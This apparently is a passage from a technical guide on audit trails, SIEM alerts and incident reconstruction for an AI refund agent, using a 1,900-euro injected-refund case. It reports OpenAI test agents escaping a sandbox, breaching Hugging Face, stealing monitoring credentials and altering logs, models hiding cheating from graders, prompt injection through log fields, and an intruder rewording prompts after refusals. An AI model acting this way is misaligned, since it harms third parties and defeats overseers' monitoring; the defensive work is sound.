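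A long message is much harder to guess than a customer number, but many refund messages are short. "Please refund order 48213" has only 100,000 variants if order numbers have five digits. Length also gives no protection against someone who has a copy of the message, such as an intruder who took the chats before they were erased. The intruder could hash the copy, find the matching hash in the log, and learn when the customer wrote and how much she received.

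The remedy is to add a random value to each text before hashing it:

h = H(s ∥ text)

Here s is 32 random bytes, which the retailer stores next to the text inside the encrypted file. An investigator who can decrypt the file can check the hash as before. When the retailer destroys the key, s becomes unreadable too, and without s nobody can check a guess against the hash, even if they have the exact message. The Working Party described a similar technique, a keyed hash whose key the company then deletes, and compared it with assigning a random number and destroying the list that links the number to the original data. Storing s in the encrypted file works only if no other copy of s exists, so the retailer must not write it in the event record.

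The same hash can be personal data for one party and not for another. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances, because it depends on whether the party concerned has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. A witness who holds only the roots of the retailer's log has no such means. The retailer can link the hash to the customer until it erases the text and the random value. It can also link the order number in the same record to the customer for as long as it keeps the order.

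### Copies at the model provider

The retailer must do more than erase its own copy of the customer's message, because the agent also sent the message to the company that runs the model. The GDPR requires the retailer to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In practice, the model provider usually deletes its copy when its standard retention period ends.

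Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless the law required longer. Some features, such as stored conversations, kept text until the customer deleted it. Anthropic's retention period was also generally 30 days, but it could be up to two years for content that its systems had flagged as a breach of its usage policy. A refund chat with an injected instruction might well trigger such a flag. Providers change these terms, so the retailer should save the version in force with its configuration records.

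Some business customers can get zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store their inputs and outputs after answering. It usually requires the provider's approval and excludes features that depend on stored text. The retailer should check whether any feature its agent uses saves conversations on the provider's side.

Zero retention also means that the provider has no copy of the model calls to support the retailer's own record. Even with the standard 30-day retention, the provider's copy will often be gone before a customer disputes a refund. For chats with health details, the privacy benefit of zero retention probably outweighs the loss of evidence, provided that an outside witness holds the roots of the retailer's log.

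### When a court stops deletion

A lawsuit that doesn't involve the retailer can also prevent a provider from deleting data as promised. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted the logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and feared that users who had obtained articles this way were more likely to delete their chats.

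OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its commitments to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. It covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero retention. Customers with zero retention were protected because there were no logs to preserve, which is stronger protection than a promise to delete logs after 30 days.

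The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI could resume its normal deletion schedule, but the logs already saved under the order stayed available for the case, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the newspapers identified. The parties then disputed how much the newspapers could see. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

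The retailer could receive a similar order about its own logs. A legal hold on the locked files would not keep them readable if the nightly job kept deleting their keys. The job should check a list of holds before it deletes any key, and the retailer's lawyers should be able to add a run, a customer or a month to that list. If the order covers data that a customer has asked the retailer to erase, the retailer should tell the customer why it is keeping the data, let only the people handling the case access it, and delete the key when the order ends.

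## Sending records to a SIEM and writing alerts

The audit store keeps the records of run 187 safe, but nobody reads them until something has gone wrong. The agent paid out the 1,900 euros at 02:14, and the retailer did not look into it until the next morning. To find out sooner, the retailer can send a copy of its event records to its SIEM and write rules that raise an alert.

### What a SIEM does with a record

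A SIEM first collects the records. Some programs send them as events happen, and the SIEM fetches the rest every few minutes. It then converts all the records to a common schema, a shared set of field names, so that one search covers every source.

One such schema is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open standard that many security suppliers support. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, has its own, and points out that a search someone wrote for login or cloud logs then also works on events from an AI provider. The harness might write record 24 like this, in shortened form and with fictitious values:

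```
{"run": "2026-09-15/187", "record": 24, "prev_hash": "07d4",
 "time": "2026-09-15T02:14:07Z",
 "trace_id": "4c1f9a2e7b3d48e6a05c7d1284f6e93b",
 "model": "example-model",
 "tool": "issue_refund", "order": "48213", "amount_eur": 1900.00,
 "policy_version": 41, "limit_eur": 2000.00, "verdict": "allow",
 "approval": "not requested",
 "key": "finance-1", "payment_ref": "RF-77120"}
```

After conversion to OCSF, it might look like this:

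```
{"class_uid": 6003, "class_name": "API Activity",
 "activity_name": "Agent Tool Use",
 "time": 1789438447000, "status": "Success",
 "metadata": {"version": "1.8.0", "profiles": ["ai_operation"],
   "correlation_uid": "4c1f9a2e7b3d48e6a05c7d1284f6e93b"},
 "actor": {"user": {"uid": "refund-agent", "type": "AI Agent"}},
 "api": {"operation": "issue_refund",
   "service": {"name": "payment-service"}},
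 "ai_model": {"name": "example-model"},
 "unmapped": {"refund": {
   "run": "2026-09-15/187", "record": 24, "record_hash": "e81b",
   "order": "48213", "amount_eur": 1900.00,
   "policy_version": 41, "limit_eur": 2000.00, "verdict": "allow",
   "approval": "not requested",
   "key": "finance-1", "payment_ref": "RF-77120"}}}
```

The layout follows *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, which records agents' tool calls as "API Activity", the class for calls from one program to another. It puts the details of the agent and its model under "unmapped", a container for facts that have no place in the schema. Version 1.8.0 of OCSF, released on 16 March 2026 according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, adds a profile for AI operations. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, an independent rendering of the schema, lists two attributes in that profile, one for the model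 and one for the context of the exchange. Neither is meant for a refund limit or an approval, the two facts that matter most in this case, so both stay under "unmapped". Ready-made rules from the SIEM's supplier will not check for them there, so the retailer has to write its own.

Converting a record changes its bytes, so the converted copy no longer matches the hash chain. The copy therefore carries the original's run number, record number and hash. The investigator can search the SIEM for the refund, then use these to fetch the original from locked storage when she needs evidence.

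Next, the SIEM adds identity data by looking up the key "finance-1" in the company's directory. The directory shows that the key belongs to the finance department, that the agent and several clerks use it, and that the harness normally runs on two particular servers. The SIEM then correlates the record with others, for example by matching the payment reference with the payment company's list. Finally, it checks the combined record against its rules and raises an alert if one applies.

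### What to send and what to leave in the archive

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* ranks the logs an organisation should send first. Logs from software that watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour top the list, followed by those from network devices and from the servers that manage logins in a Microsoft network. The retailer should also follow that order for the machine that runs the harness. If an intruder takes over the harness, the machine's own security log may be the only sign of the intrusion.

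None of the first seven categories on the list covers AI agents, so the retailer has to rank its agent's records itself. It could reasonably give priority to records that an alert rule would use.

| Record | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, policy checks and approvals | SIEM and archive | Rules compare them with each other |
| Start of each run, with the hash of its input | SIEM and archive | Shows that a customer's message set off the run |
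| Changes to limits, keys and standing instructions | SIEM and archive | They are few, and each can change what the agent may do |
| Heartbeats and daily counts of each record type | SIEM | They reveal a failed recorder |
| Summaries of shortened conversations, memory entries | Archive | Useful to an investigator, but few rules need them |
| Full messages, prompts and outputs | Archive | Large, often personal, and partly written by outsiders |

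The full text takes up about forty times as much space as the event records. Many SIEMs charge by volume, so leaving out the text saves most of the cost. It also prevents a readable copy from surviving in the SIEM after a customer asks the retailer to erase her chat and the retailer destroys the key for that run.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft supply

Model providers offer logs that customers can feed into a SIEM. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced a platform that delivers them within minutes as files, each covering a set period. The company calls these files immutable, but a customer who may later be in a dispute with OpenAI should keep its own copies. A quickstart guide from OpenAI (2025) includes a script that downloads all the files for one type of event since a given time. For companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, Elastic collects tool calls, prompts and responses from Codex,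 OpenAI's coding agent, as well as the runs, memory access and connector calls of agents that staff build in ChatGPT.

The retailer built the refund agent on OpenAI's API Platform or a similar service, not in ChatGPT. The API Platform's audit log is much narrower than ChatGPT's. Google Cloud's *Collect OpenAI Audit Logs* describes the platform's log as covering user actions and configuration changes, such as new keys, logins, invitations and settings changes. This is the log that lost about three months of records in the winter of 2025–26.

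Anthropic's activity feed similarly records who did what and when, but contains no prompts or responses. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, new events are available within a minute and kept for six years. Claude Enterprise customers can separately fetch transcripts of many sessions, including tool calls and their results. Those transcripts leave out the model's reasoning, and by default Anthropic cuts each tool input and each text result to 10,000 bytes. An instruction hidden in the second half of a 20 KB document would therefore be missing unless the customer asked for the longer version. For programs that call the model with an API key, as the refund agent does, the Compliance API supplies no message text.

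The feed also starts only when a customer turns it on. If an administrator turns it off, Anthropic stops recording nearly all activity, and nobody can recover the missing records. Anthropic still records the change of setting, so the retailer should write an alert for it. Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives a limit of 600 requests a minute for each parent organisation, which is ample for a program that fetches new events every minute.

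Microsoft automatically logs the use of its Copilot assistants in organisations that have auditing turned on. Each record contains the user, the time, the application, the files Copilot opened and details of the model, such as its name and version. It also contains identifiers for the prompt and responses, but not their text. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days.

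None of these feeds would have included the retailer's 1,900-euro refund. A provider's administrative log can show that someone created a key at midnight, which is worth an alert, but refund records have to come from the harness and the payment company.

### Three detections

The first rule looks for large refunds that nobody approved:

```
for each refund P made with the agent's key:
    if P.amount > 200 euros
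    and no approval A exists with the same order and amount,
        given before P and not already used for another refund:
            raise an alert
```

The rule uses a fixed figure of 200 euros instead of reading the limit from the record. In run 187 the recorded limit was 2,000 euros and the verdict was "allow", so a rule that compared the amount with the recorded limit would not have triggered an alert. The people who can change the agent's limit should not be able to change the figure in the SIEM. Because the rule checks each refund separately, the retailer also needs a version that adds up refunds to the same customer.

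The second rule looks for tool calls without a recorded cause:

```
for each tool call T:
    wait five minutes
    if no input record has the same run number as T:
        raise an alert
```

Every genuine run begins with a customer's message. If a tool call has no matching message, the recorder may have lost the message, someone may have deleted it before it reached the audit store, or someone may have started the agent by another route. An alert for these calls has to wait before firing, because records can arrive out of order. It also has to search far enough back, because a refund that waited nine days for approval has an input record at least nine days old.

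The third rule looks for use of the agent's key outside its harness:

```
for each use U of the agent's key in the payment company's log:
    if U came from an address that does not belong to the harness
    or the audit store holds no intended payment with U's reference:
        raise an alert
```

This rule must start from the payment company's log, since a thief who has copied the key will not write to the retailer's log. Checking the address alone is not enough, because an intruder on the harness's machine would have the right address. The second condition would still catch him, unless he also wrote an entry for the intended payment. The rule works only if the agent has its own key, because otherwise every payment by a clerk will raise an alert. Even with a separate key, moving the harness to a new server will trigger the rule until someone updates the list of addresses.

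### How many alerts are real

These three rules check for facts that should never occur together, so most of their false alarms will come from late or missing records. Detectors that rely on estimates, such as a program that scores customers' messages for hidden instructions, are wrong more often, and their false alarms add up because nearly all runs are harmless.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the retailer's 2,000 daily runs are bad, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the good ones. There are two bad runs a day, of which it catches 1.8 on average. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 1,998 runs, or about 20. The share of alerts that are real is

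(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083,

which means that about 2 of 22 alerts a day are real. If each takes a quarter of an hour to check, an analyst spends more than five hours a day on them, mostly to find that nothing happened. After a few weeks she may start closing them unread.

A second source can help. Suppose another detector compares each refund in the payment company's list with the price of the order, and has the same error rates as the first. If the two make mistakes independently, the retailer can reserve urgent alerts for runs that both detectors flag.

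| Arrangement | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| One detector that catches every bad run | 2.0 | 20 | 9% |
| One detector with 0.1% false alarms | 1.8 | 2.0 | 47% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 1.6 | 0.2 | 89% |
| Two detectors that share half their false alarms | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |

Reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, while catching more bad runs hardly changes it. Requiring both detectors to agree lowers the share of bad runs caught from 90 per cent to 81. The retailer can limit this loss by queuing alerts raised by only one detector for review the next working day.

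The last row of the table shows the case where the second detector also flags half of the good runs that the first one flags. This can easily happen if both read the harness's log and a fault there garbles the amounts. The retailer should therefore pair detectors that read different sources, such as the customer's message and the payment company's list.

### Text written by outsiders

Some text from customers will reach the SIEM even if the retailer leaves out full messages, because a tool's arguments can repeat the name a customer enters and any reason he writes for the refund. If the reason field reads "Finance has pre-approved this refund, no review needed", a tired analyst may mistake it for a colleague's note.

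An outsider may be able to forge an entry in a plain-text log that stores one event per line. If their message contains a line break followed by "02:13:50 approval granted, order 48213", a program that copies the message unchanged writes what looks like a separate event. A proper JSON encoder prevents this by writing the line break as an escape sequence, such as `\n`, inside the field.

The risk grows when a language model reads the alerts, because a free-text field can contain a sentence that tells the model to close the alert. AWS describes security teams in which a coordinating program directs AI agents that analyse logs and propose findings, and argues that OCSF's consistent definitions keep the AI from misinterpreting the data. Those definitions help a model find the amount of a refund, but they don't protect it against instructions in a free-text field.

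An agent can also write such text itself. The models in OpenAI's July investigation tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, partly by printing output meant to mislead them. Any field that holds the model's own words, such as the "reasoning" field in OWASP's examples, therefore deserves as much suspicion as a customer's message.

To treat such text as data, the retailer should limit its length, store it in separate fields that identify its source, and have the SIEM display it as plain text without active links or formatting. An analyst who reads that finance approved a refund should look for the approval record, because the text doesn't prove that the approval happened.

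A language model that sorts alerts should first assess the refund from the amount, the limit and the approval. It should receive the customer's words only in a second step, marked as quoted material. Marking helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an instruction in those words. The model should therefore have no tools that can close an alert, change a rule or write to the audit store, and its answer should be one of a few fixed categories. It may raise an alert's priority by itself, but only a person should lower it. The retailer can test this by planting a harmless instruction in a test alert every week and checking that the model's answer doesn't change.

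Microsoft's Copilot log has one flag for prompts that tried to make the assistant break its rules (jailbreaks) and another for files in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. The flags don't include the hostile text, so a SIEM can raise an alert on either one without storing it. An empty flag means that the detector found nothing, but it may have missed an attack.

### The alerts of June and July 2026

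OpenAI's monitoring raised at least three alerts about its agents' behaviour around the attack on Hugging Face. All concerned Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the agents' closed-off test environment. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security weaknesses. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

| Alert | What triggered it | What staff found | What they did |
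|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports, in which a program tries many connections to see which services answer | Agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under the agents' activity | An unauthorised user, unauthorised plug-ins and other signs of a takeover at administrator level | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
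| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Unusual identity-related calls by roles belonging to Artifactory | Unexpected model behaviour in an ExploitGym run | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

OpenAI dates the agents' first message on the server to 12 May, 46 days before the port sweep, so a trace of the behaviour existed more than six weeks before the first of these alerts.

The alert on 27 June worked. Responders traced it to the right test and recognised both the message board and the route into the network, but the run continued. The agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the previous evening, and they went on to install plug-ins that let them run commands on it. A better detection rule would not have helped, because the staff already had the important facts and judged them harmless enough.

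The response of 5 July was much stronger, but it dealt with the server and did not change the agents' behaviour. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, two weeks after the first alert.

The alert of 19 July resembles the third detection above because it concerned credentials used in ways unusual for their owner. Responders began to stop the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alert. In the meantime, at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool's own sensors. An intruder with the sensors' credentials might be able to switch off the next alert. The retailer should keep its SIEM keys where nothing the agent can reach could expose them.

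OpenAI has since expanded monitoring that examines models' written reasoning along with their actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. It also expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm. The company is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. If both limits had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

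OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. The new rule on pausing is probably the more important change, because it lets a run continue after an alert only if staff can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

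The retailer can adopt the same default if its false alarms are rare enough. A 30-minute pause delays about 42 runs. If every alert from the single detector paused the agent, 20 false alarms a day would stop it for ten hours. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would reduce this to one false pause every five days. The retailer could let that combined alert suspend refunds automatically, and let the rule on unapproved refunds do the same once tests show that it rarely raises false alarms. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) products can carry out such steps without waiting for an analyst. CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* covers them together with SIEMs.

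A SIEM receives the record only after the payment, so it could not have saved the 1,900 euros in run 187. But an automatic pause at 02:20 would have stopped the agent from making more refunds under the wrong limit before staff arrived in the morning.

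## Reconstructing an incident from the records

On the morning of 15 September, the retailer is investigating a suspicious refund of 1,900 euros. It has 30 event records in locked storage, and there is further evidence on systems that other companies run. The investigator has to use this evidence to produce an account of run 187 that someone who distrusts the retailer can check. She places a legal hold, copies the records, verifies them, corrects for differences between clocks, joins the sources, builds a timeline and lists what is missing. She starts with the hold because some of the evidence will expire within days.

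### Holding and copying the evidence

Object lock protects the event records until March 2027, but the debugging traces may disappear after a week and the model provider's copy of the conversation after 30 days. The investigator has the lawyers add run 187 to the list of holds so the nightly job does not delete its encryption key. She also places holds on the files that contain the records, the message and the order data, and asks the payment company and the model provider to preserve what they have. The hold also has to cover the change record for policy version 41, which dates from before the run.

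She then uses read-only credentials to copy everything, including every version of each file. She notes who made each copy and when, computes its hash, and works only on the copies. If an intruder has taken over a machine, staff should copy its storage before cleaning the machine. On 5 July OpenAI preserved the storage of the package server that its agents had compromised.

### Checking the hashes and the clocks

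If every earlier run that day left exactly 30 records, run 187's records are numbers 5,581 to 5,610. The retailer sends its witness one root per 100 records, so the run's records fall into two batches. The investigator recomputes the hashes of all 200 records in those batches and compares the resulting roots with the ones the witness received that night. Both match, so nobody has changed the records since about 02:17, when the retailer sent the later root. The harness could still have written something false at 02:14. If a root had not matched, she would have saved the failed result and relied on other companies' records for the steps in that batch.

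The clocks need more work. The payment company's log shows the refund request arriving at 02:14:04.9, but according to the harness, the model did not finish asking for the refund until 02:14:06.8. The payment company cannot have received a request that the model had not yet made. The investigator can estimate the difference between the clocks from one exchange that both sides recorded, with the formula that computers use to set their clocks over a network:

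θ = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

The harness sent the request at t₁ = 02:14:07.1 and received the reply at t₄ = 02:14:08.3. On its own clock, the payment company received the request at t₂ = 02:14:04.9 and replied at t₃ = 02:14:05.7. This gives

θ = (−2.2 − 2.6) / 2 = −2.4 seconds,

so the payment company's clock was 2.4 seconds behind the harness's. The formula assumes that the request and the reply took equally long to travel. The harness waited 1.2 seconds and the payment company needed 0.8 of them, which leaves 0.4 seconds for both journeys, so the estimate is wrong by at most 0.2 seconds.

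She repeats the calculation for other refunds from that hour. If they all show about the same difference, a mismatch between the clocks explains it. If only this refund stands out, she suspects that someone altered a time. She keeps the original times next to the corrected ones in the timeline so that others can check the correction.

### Joining the sources

The investigator uses the trace identifier in record 24 to find the order system's entry for the lookup, and the reference RF-77120 to find the refund in the payment company's log. These searches miss any entry that lacks the right identifier, so she also searches for every use of the key "finance-1". The payment company lists 50 payments made with that key between 02:00 and 03:00, and the harness's log accounts for all of them. An extra payment would have meant that a clerk was working at night or that someone had another way to make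 payments.

Looking up the policy version in the configuration log shows that an employee's account raised the limit from 200 to 2,000 euros on Friday 11 September at 16:20, with the comment "load test" but no waiver or end date. The agent had worked under the wrong limit for almost 82 hours when it paid the refund. It does 2,000 runs a day, so the retailer has to search about 6,800 runs for other refunds that should have gone to a member of staff.

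| Time on the harness's clock | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September, 16:20 | Limit rises from 200 to 2,000 euros | Configuration log |
| 15 September, 02:13:41 | Customer's message starts run 187 | Record 1; stored message |
| 02:13:44 | Agent looks up order 48213, price 190 euros | Record 6; order system's log |
| 02:14:06.8 | Model finishes asking for a refund of 1,900 euros | Record 24; model provider's copy |
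| 02:14:07.1 | Policy check allows the refund and the harness sends it | Record 24 |
| 02:14:07.3 | Payment company receives it (02:14:04.9 on its own clock) | Payment company's log |
| 02:14:08.3 | Harness receives the acceptance, RF-77120 | Record 24 |

### A contradiction about the approval

The two companies' records show the same amount but seem to differ on who authorised the refund. Record 24 in the retailer's log contains "no approval requested", while the payment company's record of the same refund has "yes" in a field named "approved by merchant". If a member of staff did approve the payment, someone may have removed the approval from the retailer's log, and the retailer will find it hard to claim that the agent acted alone.

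The investigator opens the stored copy of the command the harness sent and finds the "yes" already in it. The hash in the code field of record 24 identifies the running version of the refund tool, and that version's source code puts "yes" into every request. All 50 payments from that hour carry the same value, including small refunds that needed no approval. The payment company accurately recorded what it received, but the field is not evidence that a person looked at the refund. The programmer who wrote the tool probably had to fill in the field and chose the value that worked.

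Each source supports a limited conclusion.

| Source | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record 24, with a matching root | The software compared 1,900 euros with a limit of 2,000 and requested no approval | Whether the harness recorded the facts correctly at the time |
| Payment company's log | The payment company accepted one refund of 1,900 euros | Whether anyone at the retailer approved it |
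| Order system's log | The refund was ten times the price of the order | Whether the model took the price into account |
| Configuration log | An employee's account raised the limit four days earlier | Who was using the account, and why nobody restored the limit |
| Stored message and the model provider's copy | The model had received a line, made to look like a note from the finance department, that promised 1,900 euros | Whether that line caused the request |

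The investigator's report should list the missing evidence and the conclusions it affects. She has no waiver for the higher limit, so she must ask the employee why he raised it. She has no copy of the model's written reasoning either, because the supplier's contract forbids the retailer to log it. A written list of gaps can also lead to new evidence. Wijk and colleagues noted in a draft of their report on the July incident that their transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a more comprehensive set.

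### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

A person can read the 30 records of run 187 in an afternoon, but Hugging Face had far more to read after the July attack. On 27 July 2026 it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

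The list of actions came mainly from a code sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, that OpenAI's agents had taken over on a third-party provider's infrastructure and used as their base. While Hugging Face was fighting the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. They then matched the actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

Hugging Face could not retrieve all the logs from the sandbox and deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted material, so the total of 17,600 is a minimum. The agents had administrator rights on the sandbox and could have altered its logs. Redwood Research reports that agents did modify some action logs they could reach, but not the source of the transcripts its investigators used. An action that also appears in Hugging Face's own logs is therefore much better established than one that appears only in the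 sandbox's.

The attack began before the agents reached that sandbox, so the total also omits what they did earlier inside OpenAI's systems. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on how long the incident lasted. The recovered campaign ran for about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half. A customer asking when her data was exposed needs the shorter period, while an investigator tracing the attack's origin needs at least the longer one.

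Outsiders also held some of the evidence. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team's monitoring automatically catalogued 544 objects in two public repositories where the agents had left material, and retrieved 510 of them. The upload times cover 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8 per cent of the campaign. The team's own platform recorded those times, so they are useful for checking logs that the agents might have altered.

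### Why people could not read it all

A person reading one action a minute would need about 293 hours, or nearly 37 eight-hour working days, to read all 17,600 actions once. Reading a single action from each cluster would still take 13 working days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for 11 July alone, or one every 11 seconds on average, so someone following the attack live at that reading speed would have fallen behind almost immediately.

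The actions would also have been hard to understand if read one by one. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed and led nowhere. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face described the successful path as hidden among thousands of failures. To find that path, a reader has to connect an action on one system with its result on another, which may come hours and hundreds of irrelevant attempts later.

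Hugging Face did most of this work with language-model agents, which it ran over the action log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

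A model can misread a log, and the attacker's text in the log may mislead it. An investigator can measure the error rate by checking a random sample of the model's descriptions against the original entries. If she checks 300 and finds no mistake, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the descriptions are wrong, because with an error rate of 1 per cent the chance of finding none would be

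0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049.

At one a minute, this takes five hours. A person should still check every action on the path that led to the damage, since one mistake there could change the conclusion.

### How the two companies found that they had the same incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack but not name the attacker. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. The date of this contact is not fully settled, because Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* lists it under 16 July.

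After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders traced the agents to an account they had used as outside storage at a third company, which OpenAI's technical report calls Organization 1. The responders preserved the account's files and on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among them. According to OpenAI, they contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face also said that its investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server.

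The matching credentials were the weakest of these links. Several attackers can hold the same leaked credential, and OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two incidents might be the same. The matching storage account made coincidence less likely, though the agents had got into it with a credential that was also public. The server's name was probably the strongest evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have little reason to use the name of an internal OpenAI machine. Together, the three matches left little doubt that the incidents were the same.

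If OpenAI had deleted the files in the storage account as soon as it found them, it would have lost the credentials that led it to call Hugging Face. Companies that suspect their incidents are connected can compare credentials without revealing them by exchanging hashes. A match shows that both companies have the same credential. This is safe only for long random credentials. Server names and account names are easier to guess, so companies should exchange those privately.

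### Session logs from a compromised server

The best record of an attack sometimes comes from the attacker's own tools. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a server whose owner discovered that an intruder was using it to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the owner downloaded the intruder's working directory, which he or she then gave to the researchers. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, along with evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

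The session logs held the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and any refusals on policy grounds. Logs of network traffic would have shown the attacks but not the instructions behind them. The prompts show that the intruder presented his requests as part of an authorised security test. Codex recorded one policy violation and Claude recorded nine. After a refusal, he reworded the request. OALABS Research had Claude write a program to sort the sessions because there were too many to read by hand.

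When the researchers put the sessions in date order, they found that two people had used the same installation of Claude Code. The early sessions belonged to a software developer who built websites. Somebody broke into his machine on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation and the old logs to another server on 16 February. An investigator who assumed that the installation had only one user would have blamed the developer for the attacks. The refund agent's shared payment key creates the same risk for the finance department's clerks.

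Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the logs did not confirm whether the intruder had made money from the stolen data. The logs survived because he ran the agents on a machine he did not fully control. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* lists the folders in the user's home directory where Claude Code and Codex save their sessions, and anyone with access to the user's account can normally edit or delete files there. The recovered logs are therefore good evidence against an intruder who had no reason to invent them, but an employee accused of misusing a coding agent could have edited his own logs.

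Prompt logs are common enough to look for after any intrusion. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many that attackers left on machines running coding agents. A company's response plan should include copying the logs before anyone wipes a machine. They may contain passwords and customers' data, so the copies need the same protection as other evidence.

### A drill for judging a trail in advance

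The retailer can test whether its trail is good enough by reconstructing ordinary runs before anything goes wrong. Once a month, someone draws a past run at random, by a method the logging team cannot influence, and a colleague from outside that team reconstructs it. She gets only the details a complaint would contain, such as the order number and date, and an investigator's normal access. Refunds with a staff approval are rare, so the retailer should draw some runs from those refunds alone.

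She records how long the work took, what share of the steps she recovered, which verifications failed and which questions she could not answer. The share is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows for certain how many steps an old run had. She can count every step that appears in any source, including the payment company's list and the model provider's copy while it still exists. If the sources together show 32 steps and the audit trail contains 30 of them, the share is 94 per cent. The true share may be lower, because this count leaves out any step missing from every source. To test for this, the retailer can stage a run every few months and have an engineer write down each step by hand.

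The following pass marks are proposals for a system of the retailer's size and do not come from any standard.

| Measure | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time taken | One working day, including any wait for access |
| Steps recovered | Every payment, policy check and approval, and at least 95 per cent of all steps |
| Failed verifications | None, unless a second person has confirmed a harmless cause |
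| Unanswered questions | None about the amount, the approver, the limit, the model version or the text the model received |

For a run with 30 steps, the 95 per cent threshold allows one missing record. The time limit includes waiting, because a two-day wait for a password delays an investigator just as a slow search program does.

A single drill can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one run in ten, one drill has a 10 per cent chance of drawing an affected run, and twelve monthly drills have a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of drawing at least one. After a failed drill, the retailer should repair the fault and repeat the drill on a new run, because the team will have studied the old one. At least one drill a year should use a run close to the end of its retention period, when staff may have left, software versions may have disappeared and the key to the customer's message may no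 longer work.

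## What the records show about a model's behaviour

The investigator has a timeline of run 187 that someone outside the retailer can check, and her managers want to know what it shows about the agent. The records can prove almost everything about what the agent did and a good deal about who authorised it. They provide less evidence about which model was running, even less about why it asked for 1,900 euros, and very little about whether it would do so again.

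### What the agent did and who authorised it

The retailer's record and the payment company's log both show one refund of 1,900 euros, and a witness holds a root that matches the retailer's record. This is enough for the investigator to establish that the payment was made. To claim that the agent has made no other large refund since Friday, she also needs to compare the retailer's record with the payment company's list.

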